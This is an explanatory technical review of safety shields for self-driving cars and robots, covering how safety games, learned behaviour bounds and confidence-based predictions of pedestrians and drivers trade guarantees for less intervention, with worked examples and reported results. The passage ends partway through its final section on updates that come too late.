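# Relaxing safety shields with learned or statistically bounded predictions of other agents

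## What a shield assumes about other agents

A shield, also called a safety filter, checks every action an autonomous agent is about to take and replaces any that could lead to harm. The agent may be a self-driving car or a warehouse robot, and it may choose its actions using a policy learned through reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward for success. Shields suit learned policies particularly well because nobody has to understand how the policy chose an action to check whether the action is safe.

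A shield needs a model of the world around the agent. If that world includes pedestrians, other drivers or rivals, the model has to cover what they might do next. The traditional assumption, which is also the most cautious, is that they might do anything physically possible. This keeps people safe but stops many robots from getting their work done. Researchers have therefore tried to narrow the assumption with data on how people actually behave, which raises the question of what guarantee remains.

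Shielding came into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place the shield either before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, offer both versions as a software library. The user chooses the replacement action, such as braking or doing nothing, and must still supply the model.

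A shield has to act well before anything goes wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge. They also describe a 100-litre water tank. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. Once switched, the valve has to stay as it is for three seconds. Their shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. Usually some water would drain out in that time and the tank would not fill, but the shield cannot assume this.

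### The safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield for the tank as if an opponent controlled the flow, even though no one is trying to make the tank overflow. They set up a zero-sum game between two players. One chooses the shielded agent's actions and wins if harm never occurs, while the other chooses everything else and wins if it does.

Treating other agents as hostile needs some defence when they are people, since most pedestrians try to avoid being hit. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) defends the assumption with an example involving two film robots, WALL-E and EVE. WALL-E is collecting rubbish when EVE arrives, and WALL-E knows neither her program nor her exact goal. The only safe assumption is that she might do anything physically possible for her. Platzer distinguishes this analytic competition, in which the analysis treats EVE as hostile whether or not she is,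 from the true competition of a robot football match.

For motion in discrete time steps the whole game fits into one equation, which Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives in essentially this form:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over a, min over b in B, of V(f(x, a, b)) }

Here x is the state, meaning everyone's position and speed. The function g gives the safety margin, for example the gap between car and pedestrian minus the smallest acceptable gap, so a negative g means harm. The shielded agent's action is a, and the actions of all the others are b. B is the assumed action set, which contains all the actions by the others that the shield protects against. The model of motion, f, gives the next state from the present state and both sides' actions.

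The value of a state is the current margin or the value of the next state, whichever is lower. The shielded agent picks the action that makes the next state's value as high as possible, and the others, who already know the pick, reply with the action in B that makes it as low as possible. Letting the others choose second at every step adds further caution. V(x) is therefore the lowest margin that will ever occur if play starts at x and both sides play perfectly. Because the current margin stays inside the min, safe driving later cannot make up for a collision now.

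V appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves it by iteration. The first estimate sets V equal to g, which covers only the present. Substituting that estimate into the right-hand side gives a new one that covers one step ahead, and substituting again extends it to two. The values never increase from one iteration to the next, and for many systems they converge.

The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, called the winning region in the literature on games. From any of these states, the shielded agent can avoid harm whatever the other agents do within B. The remaining states form the unsafe set, where the others can force harm however well the agent responds. An unsafe state may not look dangerous, because the collision may still be seconds away. Since a state includes speeds as well as positions, neither set can be drawn as a single fixed region on a map. Wang, Cohen and colleagues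 (2026) compute the safe set for a small vehicle on a race track in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. They find that it shrinks away from the track's edges as speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

The action a that achieves the maximum in the equation is the fallback action, the agent's best defence in that state. A simple shield allows a proposed action if the next state has V ≥ 0 for every b in B, and otherwise substitutes the fallback. Wang and colleagues note that this abrupt switching can make a vehicle jerk back and forth at the boundary of the safe set, so some shields instead search for the safe action closest to the proposed one.

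### The guarantee and its condition

The shield guarantees that no harm occurs if play starts in the safe set, the other agents never act outside B, and f describes the motion correctly. This holds because in a safe state both numbers inside the min are at least zero, so the margin is acceptable now and there is at least one action after which the next state has V ≥ 0 for every b in B. The shield allows only such actions, so the next state is also safe, and the same argument applies there. With Platzer's differential game logic, a computer can check proofs of such conditional guarantees for continuous motion. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find machine-checked proofs for all five of their difficult cases, including a train's braking system.

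Proving that a shield is safe if its assumptions hold does not show that they do hold. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something that the model rules out, the game counts as won for the shielded agent from then on. This is a reasonable convention, since no shield can work in every conceivable world, but it means that the calculation ignores what happens after the assumption fails. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) show a physical case in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. Their small quadrotor was learning to fly up and down near the ground when they switched on a fan, a disturbance it had never encountered. Even with a worst-case safety policy in charge, the vehicle could hit the ground.

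Suppose B shrinks to a subset B′ and nothing else changes. Any strategy that kept the shielded agent safe against everything in B also keeps it safe against everything in B′, so every safe state remains safe, and some unsafe states may become safe. The same result follows from the equation. A minimum over fewer options cannot be lower, and neither the max nor the outer min can reverse that, so V either rises or stays the same in every state and in every round of the computation.

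A smaller assumed set can only enlarge the safe set, so the shield will interfere less. But the added states are exactly those from which the other agents could still force harm with a move that B′ leaves out. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a difficult trade-off for designers, because generous bounds on the unknown restrict what the agent may do, but if the bounds fail to capture what really happens, the guarantee may not apply to the real system.

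### A car and a pedestrian

A car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and, for simplicity, can only hold its speed or brake at 5 m/s², without swerving. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop, so it must start braking at least 10 m before a pedestrian crossing to stop in time. If it holds its speed from that point, it clears the crossing after 15 m, with 10 m to reach the pedestrian's path and 5 m for its whole length to pass. At 10 m/s, that takes 1.5 s.

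One shield allows for a pedestrian who moves at up to 2 m/s, a gentle jog. Such a pedestrian covers 3 m in 1.5 s, so the shield lets the car pass only if the pedestrian is more than 3 m from the lane. A relaxed shield assumes a stroll of at most 0.8 m/s and needs only 1.2 m. (Even 2 m/s falls short of what is physically possible. A shield that allowed for a 6 m/s sprint would want 9 m of clear pavement before letting a car through.)

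If the pedestrian is standing still 2 m from the lane, the cautious shield brakes, while the relaxed shield lets the car continue. Continuing avoids an unnecessary stop if the pedestrian remains still. But 0.1 s later, the car is 9 m from the crossing and can no longer stop in time. It needs another 1.4 s to get clear, during which the pedestrian could cover 2.8 m at the higher speed or 1.12 m at the lower. This state is therefore in the cautious shield's unsafe set but in the relaxed shield's safe set.

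If the pedestrian sets off at 2 m/s just as the car passes its last stopping point, they step into the lane one second later, as the front of the car reaches the crossing, and the car hits them. Even if the shield detects the mistake and starts to brake after half a second, with 5 m to go, the car still enters the crossing at about 7 m/s. The relaxed shield fails because the condition it relies on is false, not because its reasoning is wrong.

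An agent can break the shield's assumption without causing a collision. A pedestrian who walks at 1 m/s also exceeds the assumed 0.8 m/s, but reaches the lane after two seconds, half a second after the car has left. In this example, harm begins at about 1.33 m/s, an ordinary walking pace. Between 0.8 and 1.33 m/s the pedestrian is unhurt, but the guarantee does not cover those speeds.

### The frozen robot problem

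The reason for taking such a risk is that a robot that is too cautious may not move. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem; others speak of the frozen robot. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

The simplest form of worst-case planning keeps the robot out of every place a person could reach. If a person can move at 2 m/s in any direction, after three seconds that area is a disc with a radius of 6 m, or about 113 square metres. At 0.8 m/s, the radius is 2.4 m and the area is about 18 square metres. At 2 m/s, the discs around a handful of people will fill a station concourse. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) write in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing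 Human Motion* that such predictions are overly conservative and seriously reduce the robot's efficiency.

The safety game is less cautious because it accounts for the shielded agent's ability to respond as events unfold. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* that it still intervenes too often. In their example, a robot car is joining a roundabout and a human driver slows to make room, but the shield holds the robot car back because it still guards against every manoeuvre the driver could physically perform. Hu reports results for a similar case, in which a simulated car meets a person crossing the road on foot or on a Segway. With a shield that reasoned only about physical states and allowed for any action open to the person, the car completed its task within the ten-second limit in only 37.6%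 of 1,000 runs, and only 77.7% of runs were free of failures. The simulated person was trying to cause a failure, and the shield used a neural network's approximation of V, which lacks the exact solution's guarantee.

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, count an autonomous vehicle that creeps across an intersection as the same kind of failure as one that stops completely. They cite earlier experiments in which performance worsened threefold at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, although freezing began only at the top of that range.

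Narrowing the set of actions assumed for other agents does not always stop a robot from freezing. Trautman argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows each person's future path exactly. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so a robot that treats their paths as fixed has to go all the way round them, even though they would have moved aside. In 488 runs in a university dining hall, a planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that modelled it. The pedestrian crossing is a simpler case, in which the breadth of B alone makes the car stop for someone who is standing still. Bansal and colleagues narrow the set by dropping actions to which a model of the person assigns too low a probability. Whether a figure like 0.8 m/s is defensible then depends on what people have done in the past and how often they exceed it.

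## Behaviour bounds fitted to observations

The most direct way to justify a figure such as 0.8 m/s is to record how people move and solve the same safety game with the observed range of actions as the assumed action set B. The guarantee still holds as long as people's actions stay within B, but B now describes a sample of behaviour, so nothing physically prevents someone from acting outside it.

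The choice of B matters because small differences in acceleration soon become large differences in position. A car that accelerates sideways at a m/s² moves ½at² metres off its course in t seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a sideways limit of 2 m/s² to represent typical driving, which allows for 9 m of movement to each side after three seconds. A limit of 10 m/s², which is closer to what a car can physically do, would allow for 45 m, and according to the paper, nearly every object would then count as a collision risk. The paper uses the same 2 m/s² limit for every vehicle, while other researchers estimate such limits from data.

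### A band around recorded paths

Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, fit a region to whole paths. They wanted a compromise between an exact forecast, which is almost always wrong, and the set of all positions a car could reach, which soon becomes too large to use. Volvo's City Safety system used the full set by checking whether an obstacle lay anywhere the car could get to in the next half second. That worked below 35 mph (56 km/h), but at higher speeds the set grew so large that the system would have intervened too often.

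Their method starts with recorded paths from one kind of manoeuvre, which they call a mode, and shifts them to the same starting point. The designer picks a share, say 90%, and an optimiser searches for the smallest band that contains at least that share of the paths from beginning to end. Each path has a variable that equals 1 if the band must contain it and 0 if the optimiser may drop it. At each moment, the edges of the band are the highest and lowest positions among the remaining paths. They call this band an empirical reachable set.

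Trying every combination of paths to drop soon becomes too slow. Finding the best four to drop out of 100 took 311 seconds with this method, compared with 0.04 seconds using a mixed-integer program, a standard kind of optimisation in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Larger, denser problems could still take more than the ten-minute limit. But the fitting can happen in advance, so on the road the system only has to recognise the mode and look up its band.

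Ten people made 1,000 lane changes in a driving simulator, on a straight two-lane road with up to three other vehicles. The driver's turn signal marked the switch from lane keeping to lane changing. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues then checked how many new paths stayed inside each band, and how much smaller the band was than a generic reachable set for a car at that speed.

| Share of recorded paths kept | New lane-keeping paths inside | Reduction in area | New lane-changing paths inside | Reduction in area |
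|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 64% | 84% | 11% |
| 90% | 72% | 72% | 68% | 43% |
| 80% | 63% | 79% | 66% | 51% |

Fitting the band to 90% of the recorded lane-change paths instead of all of them makes it much smaller, but it then contains only 68% of new paths. Some shortfall is to be expected, because the optimiser chooses which paths to drop to make the band small, which fits it to peculiarities of the sample, and because a new path counts as a miss if it leaves the band even once. Some of the misses were slight. The cumulative distance outside the 90% band was 0.17 m for lane keeping, but 1.49 m for lane changing.

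A shield's safety also depends on which paths the optimiser drops. Because the optimiser minimises area, it first drops paths with extreme steering, which are the most likely to cause a collision. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues list this as a drawback of the method, along with its dependence on recognising the right mode.

Keeping every path can still miss rare actions, because the sample may not contain them. If drivers swerve violently in one lane change out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 independent lane changes has a 37% chance of including no such swerve. Lane changes by the same ten people are not independent, so they provide less evidence about drivers in general than the sample size suggests.

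### Path regions and action bounds

At each moment, a band like this limits where a driver will be, while the set B in the safety game limits what the driver can do, such as how hard they can brake or steer. The two can fit the same recordings but give very different predictions.

Suppose a driver changing lanes accelerates to the left at 1 m/s² for two seconds, then to the right at 1 m/s² for two seconds to straighten up. The car ends up 4 m to the left, roughly one lane over, and a band fitted to such manoeuvres also ends there. An action bound of ±1 m/s² fits the same data, but it doesn't capture the fact that drivers straighten up after steering out of a lane. It therefore also allows the driver to accelerate to the left for all four seconds, which carries the car 8 m.

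The band has a different disadvantage. A robot using it has to plan a route around the whole region, as if it were a moving obstacle. Tian and colleagues object that this leaves out the robot's later responses, which the safety game takes into account. But the game needs an action bound, because the other player chooses an action at every step.

An action bound can be turned directly into a region by running the motion model forward with every allowed action. Bansal and colleagues do this with the actions that have a high enough probability under their model of a person. They treat all of these actions as equally possible, so the region depends less on whether the model's exact probabilities are right. Turning paths into an action bound is cruder. Tian and colleagues take a set of likely trajectories and find the lowest and highest control values that occur anywhere on them. This makes the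 bound more cautious, which they accept because it also covers some variation in how people carry out a manoeuvre.

### Bounds selected by a forecast

A single action bound for all driving has to cover left turns, right turns and hard braking. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, narrow the bound by reasoning that a driver who is turning left is unlikely to suddenly turn right.

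Li and colleagues ran a trajectory predictor, trained on recordings of real traffic, at a T-intersection and a roundabout, and converted the predicted paths into 4,276 pairs of acceleration and turning rate. A clustering algorithm sorted the pairs into six modes: slowing down, holding steady, speeding up, turning left, turning right and going round a roundabout. The action bound for each mode is the smallest rectangle that contains all its pairs. They then solved the safety game once for each mode and once more with the car's physical limits.

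Each solution takes hours because the state has five variables: the other car's relative position in two directions, its relative heading, and both cars' speeds. The solutions are therefore computed offline. On the road, the robot car receives a new forecast, identifies its mode, and looks up the value V and the fallback action in that mode's table, which takes almost no time. If the forecast fits none of the six modes, the car uses the table for the physical limits.

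In simulation, Li and colleagues compared this forecast-based shield with a worst-case shield and with no shield, in three traffic situations at each site. They reported 55 approaches to within one metre without a shield, four with the forecast-based shield and two with the worst-case shield. In five of the six situations, the forecast-based shield pushed the robot car off its planned path by 15% to 37% less, on average, than the worst-case shield did. In the sixth, it pushed the car 69% further. Avoiding the other car had brought the robot car up against a curb, and a second shield, which guarded against curbs, then kept moving it away from its route.

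The simulated human car drove exactly the path that the predictor had forecast, so these results show the benefit of a perfect forecast but not what happens when the forecast is wrong. Li and colleagues calculate the probability of safety by multiplying the probability of the predicted path by the probability that the path belongs to the chosen mode. But they calculate the second probability from the distances to the edges of the rectangles, and it does not measure how often drivers keep to a mode.

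The rectangles also describe predicted driving, so if the predictor never forecasts a swerve, no rectangle will contain one, however often real drivers swerve. An unusual forecast, rather than unusual behaviour, triggers the switch to physical limits. If the forecast is a left turn and the driver goes straight on, the robot car keeps using the left-turn table until the forecast changes. Tian and colleagues criticise the design for relying blindly on the forecasts, because it cannot detect when they get worse, and the bounds then get worse too.

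### Bounds that vary with the state

In the 2017 quadrotor work by Fisac and colleagues, the unknown is a disturbance, the part of the vehicle's vertical acceleration that its motion model does not account for. This disturbance replaces the other agents' actions in the game. Its bound can vary by state, so B becomes B(x).

To fit the bound, they subtract the acceleration that the model predicts from the acceleration they measure. They then fit a Gaussian process to the differences. This is a statistical method that treats the unknown function as a random smooth curve and returns, for every state x, a best estimate m(x) and a standard deviation s(x). The bound is the 95% interval:

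B(x) = [ m(x) − 1.96 s(x), m(x) + 1.96 s(x) ]

The standard deviation is small near states the vehicle has already visited and larger elsewhere, so the bound stays wide where data are scarce. The method then uses B(x) to solve the game again on a grid of states.

The quadrotor began with a cautious disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s² in every state and had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m above the floor. After ten seconds of flight, the system fitted a new bound and computed a new safe set in about two seconds, which was possible because the state had only two variables, height and vertical speed. The new safe set was too large. The vehicle soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and an online check on the model repeatedly kept it from flying low. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was larger than the first and smaller than the second, and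 the check was not triggered again. A nominal 95% interval from ten seconds of data was therefore too narrow to rely on by itself.

The 95% applies to each state separately, but a flight passes through many states. If the errors at ten states were independent, all ten intervals would hold with a probability of only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Errors at neighbouring states tend to be correlated, which raises this probability, but the numerical methods Fisac and colleagues had could handle only about 25 states at once. They also proved that the bound need only hold at every state on one contour of V, at some level between zero and the vehicle's current value, because the fallback action then prevents the vehicle from crossing that contour.

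The Gaussian assumption matters more as the designer asks for more reliability. About 5% of Gaussian values fall outside the 95% interval, compared with about 4% for a heavier-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), so the assumption is harmless at this level. But only about one Gaussian value in 16,000 falls more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with about one in 160 for the heavier-tailed distribution. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues found that the lane-change data resembled heavy-tailed distributions, so a Gaussian interval meant to cover all but one driver in 16,000 could miss about 100 times as many drivers as intended.

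The method is also difficult to apply to people, because Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbance is a fixed function of the state. Under that assumption, the interval narrows towards a single value as data accumulate. But a pedestrian in the same place and at the same speed may wait on one occasion and step out on the next. The interval would then close in on the pedestrian's average behaviour, which does not show how far they might depart from it.

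### People in general and this person

Li and colleagues pool data from many drivers in each rectangle, so each bound has to cover both timid and aggressive drivers and is wider than most individuals require. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues point out that their method can also be fitted to one individual. This suits a system that assists the car's own driver, because it can collect data on every trip, but a self-driving car usually has only a few seconds to observe a stranger in the next lane.

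Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, fit a bound to each nearby driver's accelerations in those few seconds. Their system starts with a bound deliberately set too low, ±0.2 m/s² along the road and ±0.1 m/s² across it. It draws an ellipse around the accelerations observed so far and enlarges the ellipse whenever a new one falls outside. It then uses the ellipse to compute the region the driver could reach over the next four seconds. The car makes two plans that share their first 0.4 seconds. The first is based on the driver holding a constant velocity, and the second stays clear of the whole region, so the car still has a way out if the driver does something else within the bound.

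On recorded motorway traffic, this planner had no collisions at an average speed of 19.3 m/s. A version with a fixed bound of ±3 m/s² also had none, but averaged 15.8 m/s. A version that relied on the constant-velocity forecast alone collided in 27% of runs. The faster planner left less room for error than the fixed-bound version, with a closest approach to another vehicle of 1.5 m rather than 6.5 m. The collision rates are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests few runs, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence about rare manoeuvres. Planning took 34 milliseconds per cycle, which is fast enough for use on the road. Yang and colleagues also tested the system on one-tenth-scale vehicles.

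The proof of safety for normal driving requires the ellipse to stay unchanged for longer than the four-second planning horizon, so it holds only while the other driver does nothing more extreme than they have already done. Ten seconds of steady cruising reveals almost nothing about how hard a driver would brake in an emergency, and the first hard braking both breaks the assumption and triggers the update. Yang and colleagues note that including the most extreme actions in the initial data makes the method compatible with worst-case analysis. But the ellipse never shrinks, so a car that started with those data would remain as cautious as the worst-case shield however long it observed the other driver.

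## Behaviour models with a running estimate of confidence

The bound that Yang and colleagues fit to each driver can only widen, and the shield of Li and colleagues keeps using a forecast after it has gone wrong. To relax and tighten as needed, a shield has to measure how well its behaviour model fits the person it is observing. Several research groups measure this with a single confidence parameter, β. When β is high, the shield guards only against actions that are likely under the model. As β falls, it guards against more actions, up to every one that is physically possible.

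### The noisily rational model

The parameter comes from a model of choice used in economics and cognitive science, which assumes that people usually do what serves their goals, but not always. Each action u has a reward R(u), and the person chooses u with probability

P(u) = exp(βR(u)) / Σ exp(βR(u′))

where the sum runs over all available actions u′. For someone walking to a door, R(u) could be minus the length of the shortest route that begins with the step u. When β is 0, every exponential equals 1, so all actions are equally probable and the goal has no influence. When β is large, almost all the probability falls on the best action.

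Suppose a pedestrian can carry on along the pavement (R = 0), drift towards the kerb (R = −1) or step into the road (R = −3).

| β | Carries on | Drifts to the kerb | Steps into the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.8% | 34.2% | 28.0% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 2 in a billion | practically 0 |

Because β is unknown, the shield assigns each possible value a probability, called a belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the belief in each β by the probability of the observed action under that β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the three values start out equally probable and the pedestrian steps into the road, the belief in β = 0.1 rises to 89% and the belief in β = 20 falls almost to zero. The predicted chance of a step into the road, averaged over the three values in proportion to belief, rises from 11% to 25%.

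Confidence rises more slowly than it falls. If the pedestrian carries on along the pavement instead, the belief in β = 20 rises only from 33% to 48%, because carrying on is also fairly probable at the lower values. The belief takes seven such observations to pass 90%.

A long record of expected behaviour makes the shield slower to react. If the pedestrian steps into the road after those seven observations, most of the belief moves to β = 1 and only 9% to β = 0.1. The predicted chance of another step into the road is about 6%, compared with 25% for a pedestrian with no record.

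### From rationality to confidence

Economists and cognitive scientists usually read β as a measure of how rational a person is. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead proposed reading it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's behaviour. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill may look irrational to the robot only because its model doesn't include the spill. The robot maintains a belief over about ten values of β. Between observations, it moves this belief slightly back towards an even spread, so older observations gradually count for less.

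Fisac and colleagues tested this by recording 48 walks by 16 people and replaying them around a simulated quadcopter, with β estimated, fixed at 0.05, or fixed at 10. When people walked around a spill missing from the model, the quadcopter that estimated β generally kept farther from them than either fixed version did, and arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster. Estimating β made little difference when the model was complete. The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter, so the test does not show how well the method works when people do.

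The quadcopter's planner rejected any point on a route where the predicted probability of a collision exceeded 1%. It used the highest risk at any single moment as an estimate of the risk for the whole flight, because calculating the total exactly would have taken too long. A flight with a 1% risk at each of ten moments therefore counted as a 1% risk, although the total would be almost 10% if the risks were independent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

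Computing speed has since become less of an obstacle. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) used a graphics processor to update predictions 125 times a second for one person and 11 times a second for five people in a room. Their robot still had near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour.

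It also ran into the frozen robot problem, because the predictions for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues responded by giving fast movement a very large negative reward, in effect minus infinity, for anyone the camera detected as stationary. An action with that reward has zero probability for every positive β, so its probability stays at zero however far confidence falls. This excludes a sudden start, which is the action that matters for the pedestrian standing 2 m from the lane in the earlier example.

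### Reachable sets indexed by confidence

The assumed action set B changes whenever β does, and solving for the new safe or reachable set can take hours. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, do this work in advance. They start from a neural network that forecasts another car's acceleration and steering as Gaussian distributions, and divide the variance by β. The forecast is unchanged at β = 1, and its standard deviation is nearly six times as large at the minimum, β = 0.03. They then cut off the tails to bound the driver's actions. A second neural network, trained for a continuous range of such bounds, takes about four milliseconds to return the region that the car could reach in three seconds.

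Nakamura and Bansal tried the confidence estimate on two recorded scenes in which the forecaster did badly. In one, a driver begins a U-turn from the rightmost lane while the robot car approaches at 21 m/s. With the estimate, the robot car detects the danger 52 m before the stop line and brakes at 4.2 m/s². Without it, the car detects the danger 10 m before the line and collides even if it brakes at 10 m/s². In the other scene, a driver pulls out past a stop sign, and the detection distance is 48 m with the estimate and 6 m without it. These two scenes demonstrate the method but don't test it, especially as Nakamura and Bansal tuned the minimum β by hand to make both of them safe.

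We can infer little about real drivers from settings like this cut-off. The bound keeps only the middle 7.5% of the probability for each control, about 0.09 standard deviations either side of the forecast. Even at the lowest confidence, it spans only the middle 41% of the original distribution. The resulting region can still be large, because the calculation includes cases where the driver holds the most extreme allowed action for the full three seconds. Nakamura and Bansal chose 7.5% because it gave regions similar to those from an earlier sampling method.

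A shield that looks up its sets by a parameter also depends on having the right value. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured the effect of using a wrong value, although their parameter was road grip rather than human behaviour. In simulation, their shield kept a car on the track in every run when it used the true grip of 0.92. The car left the track in 43% of runs when the shield assumed a grip 0.2 too high, and in 40% when it assumed a grip 0.2 too low. Underestimating grip was also dangerous because grip determines how the shielded car itself responds. Overestimating a bound on other people's actions is less dangerous, because a B that is too wide still contains everything they do. Sahin and colleagues add that a set learned by a neural network is an approximation, so it has no formal guarantee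 even when the parameter is right.

### Leaders and followers

These models assume that people ignore the robot, which works poorly in traffic. If a driver slows down to let a robot car merge, a model that assumes the driver only wants to get ahead fails to predict this. Confidence in the model then falls, and the shield restricts the car more even though the driver is cooperating.

Tian and colleagues therefore model the driver as a player in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a course and a follower responds to it. Each player has their own reward, unlike in the safety game. The driver's reward combines speed, comfort, progress, keeping to a path and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving. A driver who follows chooses a trajectory in response to the robot car's, while a driver who leads chooses one expecting the robot car to give way. In either role,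 the driver chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βR).

The shield has to infer both the driver's role and β, so it holds a joint belief over six combinations: leader or follower, with β equal to 0.1, 1 or 20. At each time step it does the following:

1. It compares the driver's last two seconds with what each combination predicted, and updates the belief.
2. It generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds and averages the probability of each over the belief.
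3. It discards candidates whose probability is no higher than 0.001.
4. It takes the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate found on the remaining candidates as the assumed action set B.
5. It looks up the unsafe set for that B in a bank of solutions to the safety game, computed in advance for various bounds.

If the driver is clearly a follower, the driver makes room in most of the likely trajectories, so B and the unsafe set shrink. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, the belief moves to β = 0.1 for both roles. The candidate trajectories then become almost equally probable, and B widens towards the physical limits.

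Tian and colleagues simulated drivers who played the game rationally ("modelled"), played it imperfectly ("noisy") or held their acceleration and steering constant, as if distracted ("unmodelled"). They ran 20 interactions for each type in each setting. The table shows for how many time steps per interaction, on average, the shield overrode the robot car's own planner.

| Setting | Driver | Worst-case shield | Confidence-based shield |
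|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout | Unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Motorway | Modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Motorway | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Motorway | Unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 |

At the roundabout, the confidence-based shield overrode the planner about 80% less often than the worst-case shield when the other drivers were modelled, and almost as often when they were not. Neither shield allowed a collision.

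Both parts of the method were necessary. When Tian and colleagues removed β and kept only the roles, the shield relied completely on the game model. It overrode the planner in only 11.3 time steps with unmodelled drivers at the roundabout, and 25% of those interactions ended in a collision. When they kept β but replaced the game with a model of a driver who ignores the robot car, there were no collisions, but the shield hardly relaxed. It intervened in 24.7 time steps with modelled drivers, slightly more than the worst-case shield's 23.3.

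At 95% confidence, 20 independent runs without a collision exclude only collision rates above about 14%. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of 20 such runs is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 13.9%. (Hu gives the general rule, which also covers samples with some failures.) Pooling all 120 runs with the confidence-based shield lowers the limit to about 2.5%, but only for that mix of simulated drivers. Excluding rates above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 collision-free runs.

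The unmodelled drivers were also a fairly easy case for the estimate, because they behaved the same way throughout. A harder test would be a driver who makes room for several seconds, so that the shield relaxes, and then accelerates.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 interactions between pairs of cars from real traffic, treating one car in each pair as the robot. For comparison, they computed an unsafe set with hindsight, using only the range of actions the other driver took over the next two seconds. The confidence-based unsafe set was much closer in size to the hindsight set than the worst-case set was, and fewer of the real drivers entered it. It was still larger than the hindsight set on average, which they take as a sign that it remained cautious enough. But an average size does not show that the bound always contained the driver's actions. And since the cars followed their recorded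 paths, the replay could not show what would have happened with a shield in control.

### What the pruning threshold means

The threshold of 0.001 applies to each candidate trajectory separately, so it does not guarantee that drivers leave the bound only once in 1,000 times. If one candidate has a probability of 55% and 500 others have 0.09% each, the shield discards all 500, which together account for 45% of the total probability. The result also depends on how many candidates the designer generates. With more than 1,000 equally probable candidates, every one would fall below the threshold, even though equal probabilities indicate low confidence and should make the shield guard against all of them.

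Turning the surviving candidates into a range of controls restores some of the discarded ones, because B covers any trajectory that stays within the range. We therefore cannot tell from the threshold whether B covers more or less than 99.9% of behaviour.

Even if the shield added up the probabilities correctly, the total would be only as accurate as the model. In the pedestrian example, β = 20 puts the chance of a step into the road at about one in 10²⁶, which no amount of observation could support. Estimating β selects the best-fitting version of the model, but that version can still give the wrong probabilities for rare actions. A numerical guarantee would need a count of how often real people leave the bound.

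Bansal and colleagues also drop actions below a probability threshold δ, but they prove a more limited guarantee. The predicted region contains everywhere the person can get to through actions with a probability of at least δ under their true behaviour, provided that each of those actions also has at least that probability under the robot's current belief. In their example, the robot predicts that a person will walk to one of two goals, but the person walks straight between them. A fully Bayesian predictor gave this path too little probability, and the robot collided with the person in simulation. The threshold method kept the path in its region, and the robot went around. However, the robot cannot check the condition while it is running, because the person's true behaviour is unknown, and the guarantee doesn't cover actions less likely than δ.

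### When the update comes too late

Even if the estimate works as intended and B widens to the physical limits once a person does something unexpected, the worst-case guarantee may not return. The agent may already be in a state that is safe only for the narrow B, like the car that has passed its last stopping point before the crossing.

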